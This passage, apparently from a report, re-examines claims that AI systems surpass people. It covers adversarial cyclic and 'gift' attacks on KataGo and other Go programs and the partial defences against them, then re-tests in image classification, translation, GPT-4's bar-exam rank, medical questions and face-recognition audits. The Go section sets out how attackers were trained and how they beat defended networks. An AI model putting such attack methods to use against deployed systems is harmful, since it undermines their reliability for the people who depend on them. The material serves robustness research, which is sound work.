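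Wu had expected the repair to be slow. He explained in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, under his forum name, lightvector, that the network had improved mostly on positions a few moves before the capture. An opponent who made the loss inevitable much earlier could probably still win. The network would have to learn the late positions before that knowledge could spread back to earlier ones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) first attacked the network of December 2023, which by then had received a full year of seeded training. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

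Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule called superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives, and KataGo's position collapses. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues rate this network as superhuman. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training the KataGo network.

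In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, Wu guessed at the cause. The same arrangement of stones turns up fairly often in real games where the superko rule makes no difference and the gift is harmless. When he changed the rule setting in the attacker's positions, the network's outputs stayed the same. It had apparently learned that the shape is safe, but not learned the rare order of moves in which it isn't. This resembles the shortcuts that image classifiers learn.

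Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the May 2023 attacker, running it for 293 GPU-days against the new network. Its attack now used a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training amounted to 0.7% of the victim's, or 9% including the training of the attacker's earlier versions.

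### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to preserve its ordinary strength and relied on hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a program would become safe if its training put defence first. They started with the June 2022 network as the victim. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the new victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

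Each new victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, generally in more than 95% of games when it used search. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these attackers played poorly by ordinary standards.

The last attacker in the series won 59% of games against the final victim when the victim used 4,096 search visits per move, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the attacker took 26% as much computing as training the victim, counting the earlier rounds for both.

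Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that took no part in the series, which made them a fairer test of the defence. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much computing as the victim. The other won 91% at 512 visits, using 9%. Both won few games against deeper search, and the first won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

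The defended program also became weaker at ordinary Go. When both used the same amount of search, the unprotected network from June 2022 beat it in 66% of games. A developer whose users want the strongest opponent would hesitate to accept that loss of strength in exchange for partial protection.

### Replacing the type of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack were built, or probably built, on convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of telling whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. If that was the cause, a transformer might not share the weakness, because it can relate any two points on the board in a single step.

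Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not previously played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The victim in this experiment, a transformer, had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Retraining the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, and its full training history used more than four times as much compute as the victim's, so the attack required a lot of compute relative to its target. The experiment shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, but it does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

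Results for transformers were more promising in a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it on 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board, with 30 games from each. The original attacker succeeded in 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.9% against the mixed one.

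That is a large improvement, but both networks were small and had learned from human games, not self-play. More importantly, Ju and colleagues used the old attacker instead of training a new one against their design. KataGo's May 2023 network also did very well against the old attacker, but it lost nearly half its games at 4,096 visits after the attacker was retrained.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, since the type of network is no longer a sufficient explanation. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* gives a similar explanation. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about other fights between large groups does not carry over well enough. Rings also come in very many kinds, differing in size, in what lies inside and in how many empty points each group has left. Wu expects any one attacker to settle on one or two of the flaws and leave the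 others undiscovered.

### What the defences gained

The table lists the main results from Tseng and colleagues, including those they repeat from the earlier study. The last column gives the attacker's training, including any it inherited, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
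| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
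| May 2024, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

At 4,096 search visits, every defended KataGo network lost less often than the undefended one, and search protected the defended networks better than it protected the undefended one. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games at ten million visits, while the defended network of December 2023 lost 27% at 65,536. Part of the difference may be because the researchers stopped some training runs while the attacker was still improving.

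The defences worked best against attackers that did not adapt. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, the attacker used 18 times as much computing as the defender. The researchers suggest that a faster way of producing varied attacks might let a developer train a program against enough of them to resist attackers that do adapt, but nobody has shown this to work in Go.

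All the defences failed completely by one of the standards used in the experiments, human-robustness. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary competent player could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a substantially better result. An amateur could do this in every successful attack, for example by capturing the stones inside the ring. A single such point is enough for a program to fail, but the standard only requires it to avoid mistakes that ordinary players avoid, so both types of attack expose serious flaws.

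### KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. On 29 July 2026, the project released a version that supports transformer networks, which it describes in its training log as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. It uploaded the first of them to its main training run in late August. Cyclic groups do not appear in the log's entries for 2025 and 2026.

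No one appears to have published an attempt to train an attacker against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so the latest network with a known result is from May 2024. The newer networks have had more seeded training and have a different design, and they may be harder for an attacker to beat. Their greater strength in ordinary games is poor evidence of this, because the May 2024 network was also the strongest of its type when the cyclic attacker won 75% of their games.

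### From AlphaGo's win to the discovery

Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack a little over six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. They found it between June 2022, the date of the network they attacked, and mid-December, when KataGo's training began to include cyclic positions.

This interval applies to Go programs as a family, because nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaGo, and whether it had the same weakness is unknown. For KataGo, the interval was about three years from publication. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo in that time, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited either flaw. The weakness existed before 2022, because people have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, a program published by 2019.

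Timbers and colleagues, also working on the same problem, used a method called approximate best response to attack a private copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The method also uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Their attacker won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits is at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

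The two groups may have found different flaws. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the KataGo researchers wrote that the example board in an earlier version of the other paper does not look like the capture of a large ring. He could not be sure without full game records.

### What one game can show about other systems

The Go experiments show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose repeatedly to a strategy that amateurs can counter, and that fixing one example of a fault may not fix the general fault. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for a defender because the rules are exact, an attacker has few options at each turn, and training already consists of playing to win against an opponent. They argue that if developers cannot make a program reliable in Go, doing so will probably be harder in less orderly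 tasks.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a Go game lasts for hundreds of moves, which gives an attacker time to steer towards an unfamiliar position. A system that makes a single decision about a photograph offers no such opportunity, though it may be open to other attacks.

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, FineArt and the commercial program Golaxy all lost to cyclic attacks, but these losses are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The first four programs share the same basic method of self-play and tree search, and FineArt and Golaxy, which are closed, probably use it too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend attacking strong programs in other games.

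Other training methods might also do better. One, used in programs that have beaten professional poker players, reduces regret, which is how much more a player would have gained by choosing differently. Another, used for the board game Stratego, aims directly at play that no opponent can exploit. No Go program in these experiments was based on either method, so the results provide little evidence about them.

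The computation required also limits wider testing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that both groups relied on training with computationally intensive tree search. It presents an alternative, MADRID, that searches for situations in which a program fails. MADRID does not require training an attacker or depend on how the program is built.

The win rates in these experiments do not estimate how often a program fails in ordinary use. Most people who use KataGo to review their games will rarely see the ring-shaped groups of stones that attackers exploited, and a hospital's X-ray program has no opponent choosing patients to expose its weaknesses. For systems without an opponent, the useful evidence comes from retesting them on new cases and comparing them with better-chosen people.

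## Repeating the comparison between machine and people

Researchers can re-test a claim without training an attacker by repeating the published comparison with one part changed, such as the test cases, the people or the wording of the questions. They keep the task the same, and the system too where possible. The new result may show that the claim was wrong when the developer made it, that it holds only for certain cases or certain judges, or that it still holds after the change.

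### New photographs for ImageNet

After He and colleagues made their 2015 claim, other developers kept testing new models on the same ImageNet pictures for years and may have unintentionally tuned the models to them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting 10,000 new pictures and running published models on them.

Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period, and crowd workers confirmed the labels under the original instructions. But the best model's accuracy with one guess fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses it fell from 96% to 90%, a drop they equate to about five years of progress. The margin of error on the new set is about one percentage point either way, so chance cannot explain the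 drop.

If tuning to the old pictures were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their makers had the most opportunity to tune them. The reverse happened. Across all the models, the one-guess scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope is above 1, better models lost less. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points, and the best model lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

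The models therefore kept their ranking on the new pictures, but their scores changed. If a small difference in how crowd workers filter pictures can change a model's score by ten points, the 0.16-point lead behind the 2015 claim means very little.

A later objection is that many pictures show several things, but ordinary scoring accepts only one answer. A model that outputs "desk" when the official label is "laptop" gets no credit, even if the picture shows both. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such pictures. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two valid labels for 24% of the new pictures and more than two for another 24%.

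### Measuring people again

Human accuracy had also gone unexamined since 2015. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured it again with a fairer scoring method. Three of them first reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 old and new pictures and marked it right or wrong. A single guess then counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

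This is stricter than allowing five guesses. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain of being marked correct.

Five members of the team then took the test. They practised on other pictures, wrote a guide to 431 of the classes, and consulted a dog-show judge about breeds. While labelling, they could look at 100 sample pictures of each class, compared with 13 for the annotator behind the 2015 baseline. Each labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures.

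| | Old pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used older model | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |

On the old pictures, the best model of 2020 did about as well as the five people, ahead of two and behind three. On the new pictures, all five people beat it. Their scores changed by less than one point between the two sets, so the new pictures were not noticeably harder for people.

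The models lost 5 to 8 points under this scoring, compared with 11 to 14 under the ordinary one-guess method. Multiple labels therefore seem to account for about half of the drop that Recht and colleagues found. The rest looks like a real weakness in the models, because people labelling the same pictures did not show this drop.

Although people and machines nearly tied on the old pictures overall, their accuracy differed by type of picture. On the 590 classes of objects, one labeller scored above 99% on both the old and new pictures, whereas the best model scored 95% on the old ones and 89% on the new ones. People lost most of their points on animals. All five labellers misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 pictures, mostly of objects. One of these showed a spotlight, a class on which He and colleagues' program had also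 done badly.

Shankar and colleagues report that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015. So if "human-level" means the level of people trained for the task, the 2015 claim was wrong when it was made. This conclusion is a judgement, because the two results were scored under different rules, with the original claim allowing five guesses.

The new human baseline has its own weakness, because the people who took the test also decided which answers were right. Three of them had seen the test pictures before, though they then took a six-month break. The other two had not, and they scored 95.7% and 97.3% on the old pictures, so memory does not explain the result. A shared idea of what counts as a correct label is harder to rule out. To limit this, the team mixed the models' answers with their own before the final review.

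These were research models, not products, and their scores are now out of date. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which used the same labelling method to study the remaining mistakes, notes that models had kept improving on the ordinary score. A result from 2020 cannot show that people would still beat the models of 2026.

The choice of labels also affects how large that improvement looks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al., 2020) collected new labels for the old pictures and found that recent models' gains were much smaller under the new labels than under the original ones.

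### Translation of whole articles

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (March 2018), Microsoft researchers claimed that machine translation of Chinese news into English had reached parity with human translation. By parity they meant that raters' scores for the two did not differ significantly. Bilingual crowd workers compared single English sentences with the Chinese and rated them from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and a human translation commissioned by Microsoft averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each.

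The same raters gave only 62.1 to an older human translation of the same text, made for a public translation contest, so the choice of translator changed the human baseline by more than six points.

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and two groups re-tested the claim within five months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging sentences in isolation hid some of the machine's mistakes. They hired professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of 55 whole articles and 240 separate sentences. The table gives the number of times the translators preferred the human version, leaving out ties.

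| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which version conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which version is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When judging meaning, the professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. The system translated each sentence independently. In one six-sentence article about an app, it translated the app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

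The professionals preferred the human translations into English even when they rated one sentence at a time, so context does not fully explain the result. Läubli and colleagues had changed the raters and the rating method as well as the amount of text, and they say their result does not imply an error in Microsoft's study. Their raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

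In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found a different problem in the test set. About half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences came from English news that people had translated into Chinese, so the system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the half originally written in Chinese did use a more varied vocabulary.

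Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three other bilingual people to rank translations of 503 sentences, shown in their original order. They converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from pairwise wins and losses. The comparison also included Google Translate, which the public could use at the time.

| Original language of the article | Human translation | Microsoft system | Google Translate |
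|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

Raters scored the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's system on the Chinese articles, but the difference on the English ones was not significant. On the Chinese articles, the professional raters scored the human translation well above the machine's (2.25 to 1.20), while the other three raters saw a smaller gap (1.32 to 0.94) that was not significant.

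This result would be weak evidence by itself because it comes from only five raters. But Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings for only the sentences from Chinese articles. The crowd workers had also rated the human translation of those sentences significantly higher.

The human baseline may also have been weak. In the part of the test set that was originally written in English, many of the translations Microsoft commissioned contained grammatical errors or mistranslations. Toral and colleagues suspect that an inexperienced translator wrote them, or that someone lightly corrected a machine's output.

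Microsoft's claim was right but narrower than reported. Its system matched people when crowd workers rated isolated sentences, half of which were already translations. It was also a research system, far ahead of anything in public use. In Microsoft's ratings, two online translation services scored 56.0 and 54.1.

Language models of 2026 can read a whole article before translating it, so they may not have the flaws that come from translating one sentence at a time. Tests of a 2018 system cannot show whether these newer models match professional translators.

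### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Most American law graduates must pass the bar exam to practise, and half of its 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that Stanford's legal informatics centre and Casetext, a legal technology company, ran the test together. The score was 297 according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, and 298 according to OpenAI.

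Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared the same score with different people. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported. Martínez found that this percentile fits a chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

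| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimates that 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62% of first-time candidates, made up of the 31% who failed and another 31% who passed. Since 69% passed in total, GPT-4 outscored 45% of those who passed.

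The estimates for first-time candidates depend on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who ran the original test reject the recalculation, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the July figure does not depend on those assumptions, because it comes from Illinois's published chart for that sitting. OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative, which was wrong for the bar exam even at the time, because the figure was a high estimate that held only for an unusually weak group of candidates.

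Other parts of the claim held up. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times with varied settings, and the system got 75.6% of answers right on average, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

He could not confirm the essay score in the same way. Official graders use a detailed marking guide and practise together on 30 essays until their marks agree. The original team instead compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Still, GPT-4 would have passed even with a large error in the essay grading. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270. Its reported essay score was 140. A score of 112 would be near the bottom 4% of first-time candidates.

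The prompt also affected GPT-4's score. The model got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

Martínez posted his first version on 18 May 2023, about two months after the launch. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and neither his percentiles nor OpenAI's apply to them.

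### Medical questions without the usual right answer

Language models also score well on medical licensing questions. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested whether high scores depend on the familiar form of the questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set, with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the only correct choice, which left 68 usable questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

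A doctor who knows that the remaining options are wrong can still find the answer, but a program that has learned to associate certain symptoms with certain answers may pick the most familiar option left. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi said her team had already seen models struggle with tasks such as supporting clinical decisions, and suspected that matching patterns was not enough for such tasks.

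PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the study's six publicly available models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The change made them much less accurate. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 wrong answers out of 68 for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Llama.

The counts may be total errors, which would give error rates of 9%, 26% and 38%, or only the extra errors that the change caused, in which case the totals were higher. The sample is small, but the difference between the best and worst models is too large to be chance. If the counts are totals, DeepSeek's true error rate on such questions is probably between 4% and 18%, and Llama's between 28% and 50%.

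The headline conclusion that models "just match patterns" is too strong for DeepSeek, which answered most of the altered questions correctly. The study also compared each model's score on the altered questions with its own score on the standard ones, not with doctors' scores. Questions whose answer is "none of the others" may well be harder for people too, so the drop is not evidence that doctors would have done better. It does show that high scores on the standard questions, though accurate, reflected a narrower ability than they appeared to, since several models did not do as well after a small change of format.

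The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. According to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham have tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 and Grok 4, but with a different test. They gave 21 models 29 standard patient cases, one stage at a time, and medical students graded the answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* dates the tests to 2025 and publication to April 2026.

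Given all the facts of a case, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that the models did poorly at the earlier step of listing the conditions that might explain the first symptoms. These results fit the idea that a score on complete, well-formed questions overstates what a model can do with a new patient. They do not show whether the option "None of the other answers" would still mislead these models.

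### How the claims came out

The table sorts the claims by outcome. It includes MAI-DxO, whose lead survived the stronger human baseline of 2026.

| Claim | What changed | First result | Re-test | Outcome | In public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2015 | Better-prepared people, new scoring | 4.94% error against 5.1% | People 3 to 9 points ahead of early-2015 models | Wrong when made | No |
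| GPT-4's bar exam rank, 2023 | July candidates | About 90th percentile | 68th percentile | Wrong when made | Yes |
| Chinese–English news, 2018 | Professional raters, whole articles | 69.0 against 68.5 | Human version preferred in 104 of 178 choices | Right but narrower | No |
| Medical exam questions | Correct option replaced | High scores | 6 to 26 of 68 wrong for three models | Right but narrower | Yes |
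| GPT-4's multiple-choice score, 2023 | More runs, more settings | 75.7% | 75.6% | Survived | Yes |
| MAI-DxO, 2025 | Doctors with reference works | 85% against 20% | 83.2% against 36.1% | Survived | Not yet |

In both claims that were wrong when made, the fault was in the human side of the comparison, so neither the ImageNet program nor GPT-4 needed correcting. The translation and medical re-tests did find faults in the systems themselves. The translation system, for example, gave one app three names in a single article.

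These six rows are not a fair sample of claims of superhuman performance, because researchers tend to re-test famous results that they already doubt. Läubli and colleagues, for example, say they began from the assumption that professional translators were still better.

The re-tests required very different amounts of time and money. The new ImageNet comparison took a year, and the labelling alone took a typical participant 36 hours. Läubli and colleagues paid nine professional translators about $1,700 in total. Two of the checks required no new data. Microsoft could have sorted its existing ratings by the original language of each article before it announced parity, and OpenAI could have looked up its score in the July chart instead of the February one.

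## Independent tests of products already in use

Once a company sells or gives away access to a system, outside researchers can test it as users by submitting their own cases and checking the answers. Researchers call this an audit. An auditor does not need to see the program's inner workings or the developer's test set.

Auditors have tested software that analyses faces, transcribes speech, reads X-rays and advises patients. Few of the developers had claimed that their own product beat people. More often, someone else had claimed that a system beat people at the same task, so a bad result counts against the product but does not refute that claim.

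### Early claims about matching faces

In 2014, research groups reported programs that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person at least as well as crowd workers. That year a system built by Taigman and colleagues scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark for face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) questions how widely this score applies. An estimated 77.5% of the people in the benchmark were men and 83.5% were white, and the score was not broken down by race or gender.

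The slice formula shows that if all the errors had involved the 16.5% of faces that were not white, the error rate on those faces would have been about 16%, with the same overall score. This is the worst possible case, not an estimate, but nobody could rule it out from the published figure.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, in which a program labels the person in a single photograph as male or female. The error rates they found do not apply to face matching, which is a different task.

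In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, on the same set of official portraits. All three sold gender classification as part of a package for software developers. None of their documentation gave accuracy on an existing benchmark, so there was no superhuman claim to check. But people can usually tell men from women in official portraits, so a high error rate on them would be a serious flaw.

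The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another.

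| Share of people mislabelled | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the company. Overall error rates depend heavily on the mix of people tested. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces from 2015, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error rate with that mix would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

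Picture quality might have caused the difference in error rates, because most of the darker-skinned people came from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and less uniform poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else. The set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to say much about them. But it has roughly 150 darker-skinned women and 190 darker-skinned men, photographed in similar conditions, and the difference between those two groups' error rates is too large for chance or picture quality to explain.

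Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have included too few people with the facial shapes or styles of dress and hair common among darker-skinned women, so skin colour may not be the direct cause of the errors.

### Corrections by the companies named

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

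*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups with the lowest and highest rates.

| Company | In the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
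| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Overall error rates at the three named companies also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the correction did not worsen results for other users.

Amazon's results in 2018 resembled those of IBM and Face++ before the first audit. This fits the idea that companies fix a fault faster when someone names them in public, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and their services may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper explained how to assemble the same set.

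IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its program gave a confidence score above 99%. Both figures may be right, but a customer who used every answer would get an error rate close to the higher one.

Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they released their updates and stressed the importance of training data. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until Congress passed a law.

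### Government tests of face matching

Better gender classification does not necessarily mean better face matching. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests matching programs that companies submit voluntarily, using photographs that the companies cannot see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) reported results by race, age and sex for 189 programs. The test used 18.27 million photographs, according to NIST. When programs compared photographs of two different people, they wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

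A program can also miss a true match. Grother explained that this may only inconvenience someone unlocking a phone, who can try again. But a false match in a search through many photographs puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

NIST last updated the table of demographic differences in *FRTE Demographics* on 5 March 2025. For each face recognition program, NIST sets the similarity score above which the program declares a match so that it makes three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST then compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, which makes them harder to tell apart.

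The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) summarises the results. The best program wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65. Across the ten best programs, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

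At an airport gate, a false match matters only if a traveller presents somebody else's passport. A search carries more risk because it compares one photograph with many others, and each comparison could produce a false match. At these rates, a program that compared one photograph with 1,000 others from the same group would produce about 20 false matches per search for the West African women, but only one in every 15 searches for the Eastern European men. Operators can lower both numbers with a stricter threshold, although the program will then miss more true matches. NIST also cautions that some search programs do not work by simple repeated comparison and need separate tests.

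The extreme ratios are less certain than the averages because narrow groups have fewer photographs and dividing one noisy rate by another adds noise. A photograph filed under the wrong name can also look like a false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation that in practice his company finds about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. The company has an interest in reporting a small difference, but real-world conditions may well differ from those in NIST's tests.

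### Changes in face matching since 2019

The Federation of American Scientists tracked eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. Three of them, Toshiba, Idemia and ROC, reduced the differences by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's differences grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. In 2022, Idemia had already announced nearly identical false match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. Large differences can therefore be avoided, but public testing has not led every company to remove them.

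Accuracy has meanwhile improved for everyone. In March 2026 the best program missed one in 500 true matches between two police mugshots, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. Accuracy still depends on the photographs. The best program for searching mugshots missed about one person in 30 when it searched a collection of visa pictures for people photographed at a kiosk.

NIST's figures include no human baseline. Some studies find that current programs recognise faces more accurately than the typical person, and people are also worse at recognising faces of other races. Programs may therefore beat people on average today. A trained examiner might still do better on the pairs that programs get wrong, but the Federation cites evidence that people often cannot correct these mistakes.

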